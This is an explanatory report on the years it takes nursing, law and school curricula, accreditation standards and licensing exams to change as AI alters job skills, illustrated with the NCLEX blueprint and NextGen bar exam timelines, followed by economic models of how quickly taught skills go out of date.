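# Education and Professional Licensing Lead Times When AI Capabilities Change Quickly

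## How professions set, check and license training

Professional education prepares people for occupations such as nursing, law, medicine and teaching, where a government usually decides who may practice. Teachers write the courses, an outside body approves the school, another body writes the exam, and a state board or a court grants legal permission to work. Each revises its part on its own schedule, and a change in what the profession needs must pass through most of them before it reaches new practitioners. The lead time of a profession's training is the number of years from the first sign that the training must change to the first licensed graduates trained the new way. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made lead time matter more because it can change which skills a job requires within months.

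### The decisions behind one nursing degree

A student who starts a four-year bachelor's degree in nursing in the United States in fall 2026 expects to graduate in 2030. Much of what she will learn was decided before she applied.

The faculty of her school write the courses, choose the readings and set the class tests, but they must meet an accreditor's minimum standards. Accreditation is an outside body's approval that a program meets set standards, and one of the accreditors in nursing is the Commission on Collegiate Nursing Education (CCNE). Under the 2026 standards in CCNE's *Crosswalk Table*, a program must include 10 domains, 8 concepts and 45 competencies from a list that the American Association of Colleges of Nursing (AACN) maintains. It must also select further standards that are current and relevant to what it offers. Her teachers can therefore add a unit on AI without waiting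 for CCNE, but they cannot drop one of the 45 competencies to make room for it. As a result, new material tends to be added to the old rather than replace it. The OECD's *What Students Learn Matters*, a study of how countries redesign school curricula, warns that adding topics without removing any often leads to overload and fragmentation.

Accreditors consult before changing their standards. Before CCNE (2024) approved its previous edition, a committee spent 18 months on the review and read more than 1,500 comments and survey responses. That edition replaced standards from 2018, which still held bachelor's programs to an AACN content list from 2008. The new edition takes effect on January 1, 2027, during her first year, and CCNE will judge her program by whichever edition is in force when its evaluators visit. The switch itself means little for her courses, because the only difference is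 that the new edition cites AACN's 2026 list instead of the 2021 one. AACN made its largest changes to that list in the section on concepts. *The Essentials* attributes the revision to federal standards and AACN's own framework on student access and success.

After graduation she must pass the NCLEX-RN, the licensing exam for registered nurses. According to *What's new to NCLEX?* in Becker's Hospital Review, the exam had nearly 330,000 candidates in 2025. The National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), an association of nursing regulators, writes the exam. NCSBN begins with a practice analysis, a survey of what newly licensed nurses do, and uses the answers to draw up a blueprint, the published list of what the exam covers and in what proportions. In *2026 NCLEX-RN and 2026 NCLEX-PN Test Plans* (2025), Crystal Tillman, who chaired the exam committee, describes how the current blueprint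 was developed. The committee drafted it from a 2024 practice analysis, state boards commented on the draft, and NCSBN's directors considered it before it went to delegates of the member boards for a vote in August 2025. It took effect on April 1, 2026.

According to NCSBN's *Test Plans*, this blueprint runs until March 31, 2029. It would cover a student who enters a two-year nursing program in 2026, but a student who enters a four-year program that year would take the exam under the next blueprint. If NCSBN keeps its three-year schedule, it will send out the survey for that blueprint around 2027, so the four-year student's exam in 2030 will be based on the work nurses were doing when she was still in introductory courses.

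How much this matters depends on how much the blueprint changes. Between the 2023 and 2026 editions, the share of questions in every category stayed the same, with pharmacology, for example, staying at 13 to 19 percent. The committee renamed one category, made minor edits and added new statements of nursing activities under the headings. The blueprint alone is not enough to tell whether entry-level nursing changed little in those three years or whether the headings ("Management of Care", "Reduction of Risk Potential") are so broad that a good deal could change under them without altering the percentages.

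The license comes from her state's board of nursing, which gets its authority from the legislature, and the legislature decides whether an occupation needs a license at all. States differ on this: all of them license physicians and attorneys, but only a few license florists or interior designers, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL).

In law, the state supreme court holds much of this power. Most states have let the American Bar Association (ABA) determine which schools' graduates may take the bar exam. In January 2026 the Texas Supreme Court ended 42 years of reliance on the ABA and promised simple, objective and "ideologically neutral" criteria, according to KERA News' *Texas becomes first state to end American Bar Association oversight* (2026). Florida's supreme court stopped requiring an ABA-accredited degree the same month, according to the New York State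 Bar Association's *The Threat to ABA Accreditation of Legal Education*. The dispute was over the ABA's authority and had little to do with technology, but it shows that whoever controls licensing can remove an accreditation requirement with a single order, even where reforming accreditation from within would take years of committee work.

### License, certification and registration

In everyday speech, people confuse three forms of regulation that differ in legal force. The distinctions below follow the National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022).

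| | Needed in order to work? | Protects a job title? | Requires proof of training? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| License | Yes | Yes | Yes | Registered nurse |
| Certification | No | Yes | Yes | Certified medical assistant |
| Registration | Yes | No | No | Construction contractor, in some states |

Some credentials called certifications or certificates are in substance licenses, because people need them to do the job. Nurse aides must be certified to work in nursing homes, and most public-school teachers need a license, which states often call a certificate.

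The U.S. Supreme Court gave the classic reason for licensing in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889). Anyone may need a physician, but few patients can judge a physician's learning and skill. A license lets a competent authority make that judgment for them and keeps unqualified people out of practice.

The case shows how early the approval of schools became tied to the right to work. A West Virginia law of 1882 gave physicians three routes to a certificate: a diploma from a "reputable" medical college, ten years of practice in the state, or an examination. Dent had practiced for only six years, and the state board of health rejected his diploma because it did not consider his college reputable. A court fined him $50 for practicing anyway, and the Supreme Court upheld the law. The Court also reasoned that new treatments might justify further conditions for staying in practice. This is the principle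 behind relicensing, which means any condition for keeping a license, such as continuing education or a repeated test.

Licensing covers a minority of workers, and the share varies widely by occupation. In 2025, 21.6 percent of employed Americans held a license and another 2.5 percent held only a certification, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*. The licensed share was 71.3 percent among healthcare practitioners and technicians, 59.8 percent in legal occupations, 48.3 percent in education and 6.4 percent in computer and mathematical occupations. A university that rewrites its programming courses can usually send its graduates straight to employers, while nursing graduates must first pass an exam that follows a set blueprint and get a license from a board.

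### Lead time as a sum

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, divides the delay in curriculum change into four lags. It developed these categories for national school systems, but they also apply to the professions.

- **Recognition lag:** the time before the people in charge see clearly that a change is needed.
- **Decision lag:** the time from seeing the need to settling on a plan, including the time to build agreement.
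- **Implementation lag:** the time before teachers actually adopt the plan in their classrooms.
- **Impact lag:** the time from acting until the effects become visible.

The first three, together with the training itself, make up the lead time:

*lead time = recognition lag + decision lag + implementation lag + length of training − any overlap*

In this sum, the implementation lag ends when the first students start the new material, to avoid counting the same years twice. The length of training runs from then until those students are licensed, including any required supervised practice (work under a qualified practitioner).

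American nursing had reached the recognition stage for AI by 2025. In July, AACN's *2025 Thought Leaders Assembly* (2025) brought together board members, schools and outside experts to discuss how AI might transform nursing education and to inform the association's strategy. In September, the National League for Nursing called for new curricula and urged nurse educators to take workshops and short courses on AI (*NLN Publishes New Vision Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Nursing Education*, 2025). Neither step changed accreditation requirements or the content of the licensing exam.

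The league's attention to teachers fits what countries report about delays. The OECD found that most delays arise in implementation, because teachers lack preparation or do not support the reform, and because some schools and regions move faster than others. Policymakers tend to underestimate this stage because they regard it as a technical matter. A nursing instructor who has never used an AI tool with patients has to learn to do so and then find time to teach it.

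The impact lag is not counted in the total lead time, because graduates can be licensed and working before anyone knows whether the new training made them better. It does delay the correction of mistakes. Identifying the effects of a complete redesign of a school curriculum may take more than 15 years, and governments often announce the next reform before the last one has fully taken hold, which makes it hard to tell which reform a test score reflects. In Japan, for example, the education ministry cut content and class time in 1998 and made room for a new subject in which students investigate problems across disciplines. Critics blamed the reform for disappointing international reading results in 2003, and in 2008 the ministry restored content and hours. National tests later showed higher scores among students who took an active part in the new subject. This is weak evidence that the subject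 helped, since keen students may do well in any subject, but it came after the ministry had reversed much of the reform.

### Which stages can overlap

Recognition and decision often overlap, because the people arguing that a change is necessary are already arguing about what it should be. Decision and implementation can overlap too. A school can pilot a course while a committee is still debating the standard, particularly if the course's teachers sit on the committee. In nursing, for example, AACN's member schools endorsed its new competency list in April 2021. By 2023, according to AACN's *Rounds with Leadership* (2026), 85 percent of the institutions it surveyed reported a commitment to competency-based education, in which students advance by showing what they can do. CCNE did not approve the standards that required the list until 2024. Reporting a commitment falls well short of rebuilding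 a course, but these schools had at least begun before the accreditor required it.

Exams and accreditation can also change at the same time, since different bodies run them, but each body keeps its own timetable. If a school changes its courses shortly after an exam body has fixed its blueprint, the exam may not match what the school's students study until the next revision. The OECD advises reformers to align such schedules.

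Other steps can't begin until earlier ones are finished. A practice analysis can only record work that nurses already do, so a new skill must spread through hospitals before it appears in the survey, and the committee needs the survey results before it can draft from them. Above all, students have to spend the required years in training.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that recognition takes one year, the decision two, implementation one and the degree four. The lead time is eight years, or seven if the school prepares its teachers during the second year of deliberation. If the new material belongs in a final-year course, students already in their third year can take it the following year, so the degree adds one year instead of four and the lead time falls from seven years to four. Lead times therefore vary within a single degree, and they are longest for material that students must learn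 at the beginning because later courses build on it.

### How a skill loses its value

The other quantity is the relevance period, which is how long a skill stays useful in the job it was taught for. A skill can lose its usefulness in several ways, which call for different responses from a school.

Sometimes new technology eliminates a task. When hospitals replaced X-ray film with digital detectors, staff no longer had to develop film, so schools could stop teaching that skill.

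Sometimes a task is still needed, but AI does it. For instance, software may draft a patient's discharge summary. A licensed person usually still answers for the summary's accuracy, so skill in checking becomes more valuable and skill in writing less so. A school cannot drop the topic so easily in this case, because someone who never learned to write a summary may be poor at spotting what is missing from one.

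In other cases people still do the task, but with different tools. A nurse must decide whether a patient is getting worse, and she may now do so with an AI-generated warning on the screen. For health systems that use such tools, AONL's *Nursing education must keep pace with AI adoption* reports nursing leaders' view that AI literacy may have to become a continuing competency instead of a one-time course. A nurse's knowledge of a particular product goes out of date, but she still needs to understand how patients deteriorate to know when the warning is wrong.

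A specific skill is tied to one tool, task or occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Will I need a license or certification for my job?* (2016) gives the example of computer workers who hold certificates in a single programming language or a single vendor's product. General skills, usually taken to include critical thinking and problem solving, are useful across many tasks and tools. The OECD found these two skills in almost every subject area of the curricula it mapped and took this as a sign that they are highly transferable, though the finding shows only that the people who write curricula believe they are. The distinction is a matter of degree. Calculating a drug dose, for example, is a skill that applies across different infusion pumps but is specific to health care.

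Lead time and relevance period can be compared if both are measured from the first sign that the job requires a new skill. If the lead time is eight years and the skill stays useful for twenty, the first graduates get twelve years of use from it. If the skill stays useful for only five years, they graduate three years after it stops being useful. Teaching it in a final-year course, with a lead time of four years, would give them one year of use. A school that needs eight years to remove a topic will also go on teaching it for eight years after it has lost its value.

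The central question is when the lead time for training is longer than the period the training stays relevant, and for which parts. A nursing degree may take so long that a particular charting program is out of date by the time students graduate, while the physiology they learned is still current.

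## Records of how long redesign, accreditation and licensing take

The United States took slightly longer to replace its main bar exam, which most law graduates must pass before they can practice, than the invented eight-year lead time in the earlier example. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), the nonprofit that writes bar exam content for nearly every US jurisdiction, started work in January 2018. Candidates first took the new exam, the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination, in July 2026. NCBE published the date of almost every step, so we can see how long the stages took.

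### The new bar exam, 2018 to 2028

The work began with a task force, which had three years to establish what newly licensed lawyers need to know and be able to do. It began collecting opinions in September 2018, according to the chronology in NCBE's magazine, The Bar Examiner (2025). NCBE's president, Gundersen (2026), writes in *The Bar Exam Enters a New Era* that the task force heard from more than 400 judges, teachers, practitioners and admissions officials.

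The new exam is based on a practice analysis that the task force ran in August and September 2019. More than 14,000 lawyers reported how often new lawyers perform various tasks and how much those tasks matter. Any lawyer who had ever supervised a new lawyer could answer, so some answers may reflect work from well before 2019.

Expert panels turned the results into recommendations, and NCBE's board approved them in January 2021. A committee of 21 deans, teachers, examiners and practitioners then wrote the content outlines, which limit what the exam can cover. NCBE released a draft of the outlines in March 2022 and the final version in May 2023.

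The outlines for the NextGen bar exam cover eight subjects, such as contracts and evidence, and seven skills, such as legal research and client counseling. The exam lasts nine hours instead of twelve. Stand-alone multiple-choice questions make up 49 percent of the score, according to NCBE's *The NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026). For the rest, candidates work through client scenarios, often with the relevant statutes and cases provided.

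In July 2026, 2,640 people in ten jurisdictions completed the first NextGen bar exam, according to NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026). Thirteen more jurisdictions will join in July 2027, and the total should reach 52 by July 2028. The old exam ends in February 2028. NCBE had first planned to end it after July 2027, according to *"Next Gen" bar exam to be launched*, a notice from CLEAR, an association of licensing regulators.

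Students who started law school in fall 2023 were the first who could take the new exam at the end of a three-year degree. For them the lead time was at least eight and a half years, counting from 2018, and longer if people saw the need for change before then. This figure assumes that their law schools changed their courses to match, which the exam encourages but does not require. Timothy McFarlin, a law professor at Samford University quoted in The Bar Examiner, noted that teachers commonly use sample bar questions in class. He expected the new exam to lead them toward open-book tests, because students would no longer have to memorize so much for the bar.

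### Whether NCBE added AI later

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, three years after the survey closed and six months before NCBE settled the outlines. The lawyers who answered the survey could not have reported that new lawyers were using it, so the committee had no survey data to justify adding it to the outlines.

NCBE's *NextGen UBE Content Scope* (2025), which lists the content tested in the July 2026 and February 2027 exams, still does not include AI. The closest of its 28 tasks is identifying efficient research "strategies, methods, or tools". The tested ethics rules do not cover AI either. Candidates must know the ABA's rule on competence but not the official comments on it, one of which advises lawyers to keep up with the benefits and risks of technology. The online *NextGen UBE Content Scope* for July 2028 adds family law to the subjects and keeps the same seven skills.

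Some of the 28 tasks test skills that would still help a lawyer who works with AI. Candidates must find language that should change in a draft contract or complaint and judge whether a set of sources is enough to finish an assignment. Both involve checking someone else's work. But when NCBE supplies the sources, candidates have little reason to check whether a cited case exists, which is a basic precaution with an AI-written brief.

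Many new lawyers began using AI at work before the bar exam changed. In a survey of 2022 law graduates, 48 percent of respondents called AI an important part of their work, 30 percent seldom used it and 22 percent never did, according to ABA Journal's *Early-career lawyers lean on AI every day, new NALP study finds*. These graduates finished law school before ChatGPT came out, so they learned whatever they know about using it afterward. The survey did not measure whether they use AI well.

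NCBE has acknowledged that it will have to update the exam to reflect AI. Its chief product officer, Smith (2025), wrote that responsible use of AI, including checking its accuracy and protecting clients' confidential information, will become a core part of professional responsibility. Smith called another national practice analysis "essential" but gave no date for it.

If NCBE ran that survey in fall 2027 and again took nearly seven years to get from survey to first exam, the bar exam would not cover AI until 2034. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since NCBE would not have to develop new question types and software again. The latest revision of the nursing exam took only about two years from survey to blueprint, and at that speed the bar exam could cover AI from 2029.

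NCBE will take four years and nine months to add a single full subject, family law, to the bar exam. It announced the addition in October 2023, invited comments on a draft outline in July 2024, finished the outline that November and will first test family law as a full subject in July 2028. Writing the outline took about a year, and most of the remaining time is notice for students.

NCBE's rule requires only one year's notice of a change in content, so NCBE could add AI much sooner if it didn't wait for a new survey. But it would then have no evidence from practice to justify the new questions. NCBE describes the exam's content as "directly traceable" to the 2019 survey and treats that link as central to the exam's legitimacy.

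### National school curricula

School reforms take about as long. The OECD cites a study of 11 jurisdictions in which a full national reform took ten years or more, with about two years for decisions and eight for implementation. The time from the official announcement to the first students on the new curriculum ranged from two to eight years and averaged six. In newer data from 25 countries and jurisdictions, secondary education reforms took an average of 9.5 years from start to finish.

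The six-year average is the most useful figure for estimating lead time because it covers the period until the first students begin, while implementation continues after that as the reform spreads to more grades and schools. For the bar exam, that period was a little under six years, from the creation of the task force to the arrival of the first law students who would take the new exam.

Individual reforms vary widely around the averages. Major secondary reforms in Hungary and Northern Ireland took between one and seven years, while a lower-secondary reform in Québec took 24. The OECD warns that comparing the length of each phase across countries is misleading. Phases overlap in some countries and follow one another in others. A country that involves teachers while it is still making decisions may report a short implementation phase because it did part of the work earlier. The reforms also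 differ in size, from a few subjects to an entire curriculum.

Research has not settled whether central control speeds up reform. Some research finds that whole-curriculum reforms go faster in centralized systems, which have fewer people to consult, while other research finds that small local reforms go faster than national ones. Both findings could be true, since the reforms differ in scope.

The table lists these figures with those for law and nursing. Each row has a different starting and stopping point, so the rows show only rough scale and cannot be used to rank the institutions by speed.

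| Change | Measured from | Measured to | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New bar exam | Task force created, January 2018 | First exam, July 2026 | 8.5 |
| New bar exam, from survey | Survey closed, September 2019 | First exam, July 2026 | 6.8 |
| Family law on the bar exam | Announcement, October 2023 | First test as a full subject, July 2028 | 4.8 |
| Nursing exam blueprint | Survey, 2024 | Blueprint in force, April 2026 | About 2 |
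| Nursing accreditation standards | Start of review | Approval, 2024 | About 1.5 |
| School curricula, 11 jurisdictions | Official announcement | First students | 6 on average |
| Secondary curricula, 25 countries | Start of reform | End of reform | 9.5 on average |

The times in the two nursing rows are short partly because they cover revisions of something that already existed and leave out training. A nurse who enters a four-year program after a change still needs four years to reach practice, and a lawyer needs three years of law school, usually after a bachelor's degree. Physicians need four years of medical school and then at least a year of residency before they can get a full license. Electricians usually train through an apprenticeship of four or five years. The same committee delay therefore leads to a longer total lead time in medicine than in nursing.

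Official dates also don't record changes that teachers make on their own. The OECD notes that countries often report a lag between the written curriculum and what teachers teach, but teachers can also add material before the written curriculum changes.

### How often institutions revise

How often revisions happen matters as well as how long they take. If a new skill appears just after a profession has finished a reform, it may not be added until the next one. Of 33 countries and jurisdictions that reported to the OECD, 13 carry out major curriculum reforms every five to ten years and two do so every 15 to 20 years. Another 15 have no fixed interval and make changes continuously or as needed.

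A fixed schedule keeps a curriculum coherent and ensures that a review happens, but makes it hard to respond to unexpected changes. Unscheduled reforms can be quicker and cheaper because they usually change only part of the curriculum, but they can overload it because each interest group presses for its own topic. Many countries combine scheduled and unscheduled reforms.

Large reforms in accounting have been rare. In 2025, the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) launched the biggest overhaul of its qualification in three decades, according to *Accounting Firms, Schools Must Craft Next Generation’s Future* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) by Yvonne Hinson, who heads the American Accounting Association. ICAEW may have made smaller updates during those decades.

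American accounting has changed how people qualify for a license faster than it has changed what they are taught. By March 2026, 25 states had passed alternatives to the rule that a certified public accountant (CPA) needs 150 credit hours of study, about a year more than a normal bachelor's degree. The profession's national bodies have approved a route that combines a bachelor's degree with work experience. Hinson points out that this leaves schools with fewer hours just as they need to teach AI. In January 2026, a business school accreditor proposed a standard under which accounting programs would show how they use technology to solve problems, but it was still a proposal more than three years after ChatGPT's release.

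### What the years of delay paid for

Some of the time spent on the new bar exam produced evidence that NCBE could not have obtained otherwise. Between August 2022 and April 2023, it ran four pilot tests with more than 2,500 final-year students and recent graduates. Participants who could consult the Federal Rules of Evidence generally took longer than those who could not, without scoring higher. Based on this result, NCBE decided not to provide additional legal materials. Without the pilot, it might have added them, reasonably assuming that they would make the exam more like real practice.

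A field test followed in January 2024, with 4,016 participants at 88 law schools. NCBE assigned questions at random so that a low score on a question would indicate that the question was hard, not that a weaker group of students had answered it. In October 2024, more than 2,000 people who had taken the old exam that July took a full-length prototype of the new one. NCBE could then compare the two sets of scores to estimate which score on the new exam matched a pass on the old one.

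That estimate matters to candidates. NCBE recommends a passing score between 610 and 620, on a scale from 500 to 750, and each jurisdiction picks its own. In a final trial in January 2026, 61 percent of participants reached 610 but only 47.5 percent reached 620, so the choice between those two scores would decide whether about one candidate in seven passed.

Pass rates in the same trial were four to five percentage points lower than in the prototype, and scores on the old exam corresponded to lower scores on the new one than they had before. NCBE suggests that participants may have been less prepared or less engaged, and it kept its recommended range. This explanation is plausible, since they had taken the real bar exam six months earlier, compared with three months for the prototype group. But if the later results are more accurate, the recommended range is slightly stricter than the old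 standard.

NCBE also checked for questions that were harder for one group of candidates than for another group of equal ability. It found no systematic bias and plans to repeat the analysis as more people take the exam. Most of this evidence comes from the organization that sells the exam, although outside specialists ran the comparison with the old exam and led the work on the passing score. It is good evidence about whether the exam measures consistently, but test scores alone cannot show whether people who pass it serve clients better.

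Much of the remaining time went to giving students notice. NCBE finished the outlines in May 2023, just before the first affected class entered law school, and those students took the exam three years later. A shorter period would have meant changing the exam after students had chosen some of their courses. The field test, the prototype and the final trial all took place while that class was in law school, so they added little or nothing to the total time.

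If NCBE could have saved time, it was therefore mostly in the five years and four months before May 2023. The survey took about two months of that period. Sixteen months then passed before the board approved the recommendations, and the final outlines came 14 months after the drafts. During those 14 months NCBE was also running its pilots, and public comments may have improved the outlines. The dates alone do not show how much of this time was useful work and how much was waiting for committees to meet and agree.

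NCBE's new bar exam was ready by July 2026, but most jurisdictions had chosen to start using it in 2027 or 2028. Each jurisdiction needs approval from its own court and has to prepare its staff and graders. Those that start later can learn from the first exams, but for up to two years their candidates take a test that NCBE has already replaced.

Despite eight years of preparation, the NextGen bar exam had a serious failure on its first day. At the convention center in Yakima, Washington, a network problem kept most candidates from starting, and the state canceled the exam for them. The problem affected 647 people, nearly a fifth of everyone registered nationwide. NCBE had deliberately interrupted the Wi-Fi during its January trial without losing any answers, but it held that trial in four other cities. The candidates could take a makeup exam in September, wait until February 2027 or withdraw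 for a refund (Mehta, *The First ‘NextGen’ Bar Exam in July Had Some Major Issues*). In December NCBE contributed $50,000 to a fund to reimburse them (Hill, 2026, *NCBE kicks in $50K to Washington bar examinee reimbursement fund*).

### Washington's emergency licenses in 2020

After the failure in Yakima, the deans of Washington's law schools asked the state supreme court to license the affected graduates without an exam. The court had licensed graduates this way in 2020, when the pandemic made it dangerous to gather candidates in one room. It granted an emergency "diploma privilege" that let graduates of ABA-accredited law schools practice without taking the exam. The state went back to the exam at the next cycle.

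The order shows how quickly a court can remove a step that normally takes a summer of study and a wait for results. But it shortened only the last few months of a process that still included three years of law school. An emergency waiver can get people into practice sooner, but it doesn't update their training. The court also relied more heavily on accreditation, since the degree was now the main evidence that a graduate was competent.

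A graduate licensed this way had no bar exam score to take to another state. This drawback was clear at the time, and Mehta notes that those who wanted a score could still sit for a later exam. Any harm to clients is harder to measure. A researcher could compare complaints and disciplinary cases against the 2020 graduates with those against the classes just before and after, but would have to allow for the pandemic's effects on how the 2020 graduates finished their studies and began work.

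## Economic models of training for skills that go out of date

A long lead time does more harm when the taught content ages quickly. The simplest way to combine lead time and the rate of aging is with a half-life, the time it takes for half of the taught content to stop being useful, assuming it loses relevance at a constant rate.

### How much content is still relevant at graduation

If the content matched the job when the lead time began, then

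*share still relevant = 2^(−L/h)*

where L is the lead time and h is the half-life, both in years. Take a lead time of seven years, about what NCBE needed to get from its survey of lawyers to the first new bar exam.

| Half-life of the content | Share still relevant after seven years |
|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 14% |
| 10 years | 62% |
| 20 years | 78% |

These half-lives are illustrative, and the evidence for any particular figure is thin. *AI-accelerated End-to-End Framework for Rapid Professional Upskilling* (2026) gives roughly two and a half years for technical skills, but takes the number from another source. ERE's *Let's not obsess about disappearing skills*, a critique in the trade press, traces the half-life idea to a 1969 article that used the rate at which five programs renamed their courses to estimate how fast engineering knowledge was aging. A department can rename a course without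 changing what it teaches, or change what it teaches without renaming the course.

Most programs mix content that ages at different speeds. Suppose 70 percent of a nursing curriculum is durable material such as physiology, with a half-life of 30 years, and 30 percent concerns particular tools, with a half-life of 2.5 years. After seven years, 85 percent of the durable part and 14 percent of the tool part are still relevant:

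*0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.14 ≈ 0.64*

Nearly all of that 64 percent is durable material. The tools took up 30 percent of the curriculum but account for only about 4 of the 64 percentage points. Cutting the lead time to four years would raise the total to 74 percent.

A single half-life describes such a mixture badly. Someone who saw this curriculum fall to 64 percent in seven years would infer a half-life of about 11 years and expect 28 percent to be left after 20 years. The true figure would be 44 percent, because the training in tools goes out of date first and the rest ages slowly.

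The formula also counts only old content that is still current. It leaves out new skills that the job now requires but the course never taught, so 64 percent does not measure how well graduates are prepared. And it weights all content equally, although an outdated rule about drug interactions can do far more harm than an outdated charting lesson.

The model's biggest omission is sudden jumps. A half-life of 2.5 years means that each piece of content has about a 24 percent chance of going out of use in any given year. Across hundreds of unrelated tools, the losses average out to a smooth decline. But if a school teaches only one charting system, there is a 14 percent chance that hospitals still use it after seven years, and if they don't, the whole lesson is obsolete. If a single AI release replaces many tools at once, even a school that teaches many different tools can lose most of that content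 in a year.

A fall in demand for a skill does not always lower the wages of the people who have it. *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020) describes research on what happened after Apple announced that it would stop supporting Adobe Flash, a tool for web animation. Demand for Flash skills quickly collapsed, but this did not hurt programmers' wages because they soon learned other technical skills.

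### Why experience pays less in fast-changing careers

Deming and Noray's own model follows workers after they graduate. A worker leaves school with a stock of skill, H, and adds an amount a each year through practice, with a larger a for people who learn faster. Each year, new tasks replace a share Δ of the old ones. Her practice at the old tasks then stops being useful, and she has to learn the new ones from scratch. In year t she earns

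*w × [H + (t − 1)a] × (1 − Δ)^(t − 1)*

where w is what the career pays per unit of skill. The part in brackets grows by the same amount every year, while the last factor shrinks by the same percentage every year. That factor is constant decay again: if 4 percent of tasks change each year, the half-life is 17 years, and if 1 percent do, it is 69 years.

Suppose two graduates each start with earnings of 100 and add 12 units of skill a year. After ten years, the graduate in a career with 4 percent skill turnover earns 146, and the one in a career with 1 percent turnover earns 199. Both learned equally fast, but the first graduate's skills went out of date faster, so her earnings grew more slowly.

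The model also predicts that able workers are more likely to leave fast-changing careers. Suppose an engineering degree provides 100 units of skill for engineering, where 4 percent of tasks change each year, and 50 units for another field, where 1 percent of tasks change. Both fields pay the same per unit of skill. The table applies the formula to two engineers deciding whether to switch fields.

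| | Engineering, at the start | Other field, at the start | Engineering, after ten years | Other field, after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower learner (adds 5 a year) | 100 | 50 | 100 | 90 |
| Faster learner (adds 12 a year) | 100 | 50 | 146 | 154 |

The slower learner still depends mostly on her degree, so she stays in the field where it is worth most. The faster learner has by now learned more at work than at school, and she earns more by moving to a field where less of that learning goes out of date. Deming and Noray assume for convenience that she can take all of it with her, but they report that their predictions also hold if only part of it transfers.

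They found both patterns among American graduates but acknowledge that other things also shape earnings, such as promotion ladders and differences in the training employers offer. The model also holds w fixed, though a field that keeps losing its experienced people might have to pay more to keep them.

### The case for general education

One response to specific skills losing their value quickly is to teach more general ones. Krueger and Kumar (2003), in *Skill-specific rather than General Education*, make this case for whole economies. In their model, general education costs more than vocational education but lets people work with new technologies, while vocational education prepares them only for established methods. Firms decide how much new technology to adopt, and their costs rise disproportionately as they adopt more. Where generally educated workers are scarce, their wages are high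 and firms adopt less.

In Krueger and Kumar's model, a country with mostly vocational education can keep up when new technologies arrive slowly but falls behind when they arrive faster. Faster arrival also raises the optimal subsidy for general education. Krueger and Kumar suggest that European vocational schooling may have worked well in the 1960s and 1970s but held back growth in the 1980s and 1990s.

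Krueger and Kumar (2003), in *US-Europe Differences in Technology-Driven Growth*, estimated the size of this effect by fitting a version of the model to manufacturing data, basing Europe's education policy on Germany's and Italy's. In the model, productivity in the 1990s grew 4 percent a year in the United States and 3.2 percent in Europe. They then replaced Europe's policies in the model with American ones, one at a time. Lighter product regulation added 0.03 percentage points to European growth, and lower costs of firing workers added 0.15. American education subsidies added 0.62, which closed the rest of the gap.

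That last figure depends partly on how they adjusted the assumed productivity of firms that use established methods, which they did at each step to keep the wage premium for general education at its observed level. When they held that productivity fixed, education policy added 0.46 points and left 0.19 of the gap unexplained. They also concede that the model may be "geared towards" a large role for education, because people's schooling in the model determines their occupation for life.

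Krueger and Kumar's result is also hard to apply to professional training because they count university degrees, including a bachelor's degree in nursing, as general education. Their conclusion held when they removed graduates in the humanities, arts and education, but they did not separate the general and specific parts of a professional degree. Their result is therefore better evidence about how many people should get a broad education than about how much physiology nurses should study.

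Gould, Moav and Weinberg (2002) argue in *Skill obsolescence and wage inequality within education groups* that technological progress makes some skills obsolete, and that individuals cannot know in advance which ones. Workers who have invested mainly in technology-specific skills lose more when the technology changes, so this uncertainty creates a "precautionary" demand for general education, much as the risk of fire creates a demand for insurance.

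Suppose training on one tool leads to a wage of 100 if the tool survives and 40 if it does not, and the chance of survival is 60 percent. The average wage is 76. A general course leads to a wage of 75 if the tool survives and 70 if it does not, for an average of 73. Someone who cares only about the average will choose the tool, but a cautious person may accept an average three units lower to avoid the risk of earning 40. If the wages from tool training were 112 and 22 instead, their average would still be 76, but the general course would be more attractive to the cautious person.

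### The case against relying on general education

Specific training pays well at the start of a career, when many graduates have loans to repay. Deming and Noray report that computer science and engineering graduates earned about 45 percent more than other graduates early in their careers and 33 percent more by age 50. The advantage shrank because their skills went out of date faster. Deming and Noray also cite a study which found that countries with more vocational training had lower unemployment among young people entering work but higher unemployment later in life.

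In a licensed profession, patients and clients also need new practitioners to be competent from their first day. A nurse who has excellent reasoning skills but can't operate an infusion pump isn't ready to work unsupervised.

General skills are also harder to teach. Deming (2022), in *Four Facts about Human Capital*, concludes that educators know how to build literacy and numeracy but do not understand well how to build higher-order skills such as problem-solving and teamwork. These higher-order skills are also hard to test. An examiner can check whether a candidate calculated a dose correctly, but a problem-solving question may only test whether the candidate has seen a similar case. Licensing boards must be able to defend a decision to fail someone, so they have reason to test skills with clear right answers.

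*New Technologies and Inequality* (2025) points out that even if adaptability were innate, fast learners would tend to get more education. The ability of educated workers to adapt therefore doesn't prove that school taught them to adapt. If adaptability is innate, adding general courses would do less than a comparison of graduates and non-graduates suggests.

Another problem is that AI can supply some of what general schooling provides. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) divides a worker's knowledge into codified knowledge, which can be written down and taught in school, and judgment gained through practice. In its model, AI adds to everyone's codified knowledge. If one worker has 10 units of it and another has 8, the first has 25 percent more. If AI gives each of them 20 more units, they have 30 and 28, and the lead shrinks to 7 percent. Both may be more productive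 than before, but the extra schooling earns a smaller premium.

Practical judgment becomes more valuable if it complements codified knowledge, unless it concerns routines that AI has replaced. In American wage data, Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that the return to a year of schooling fell about 7 percent from its previous value in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed. The return to experience rose early in careers and fell late in them.

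This only partly weakens the case for general education. Levy Yeyati and colleagues count years of schooling, which include both general and specific courses, and most of the return to schooling remained. Their model does give schools a reason to favor supervised practice over more lectures in both general and specific subjects.

### How training delays cause shortages and gluts

Students choose what to study based partly on current pay, but they graduate years later. Freeman (1976), in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers*, showed how this delay can cause wages to swing. The model is called a cobweb because of the shape the swings trace on a supply and demand graph.

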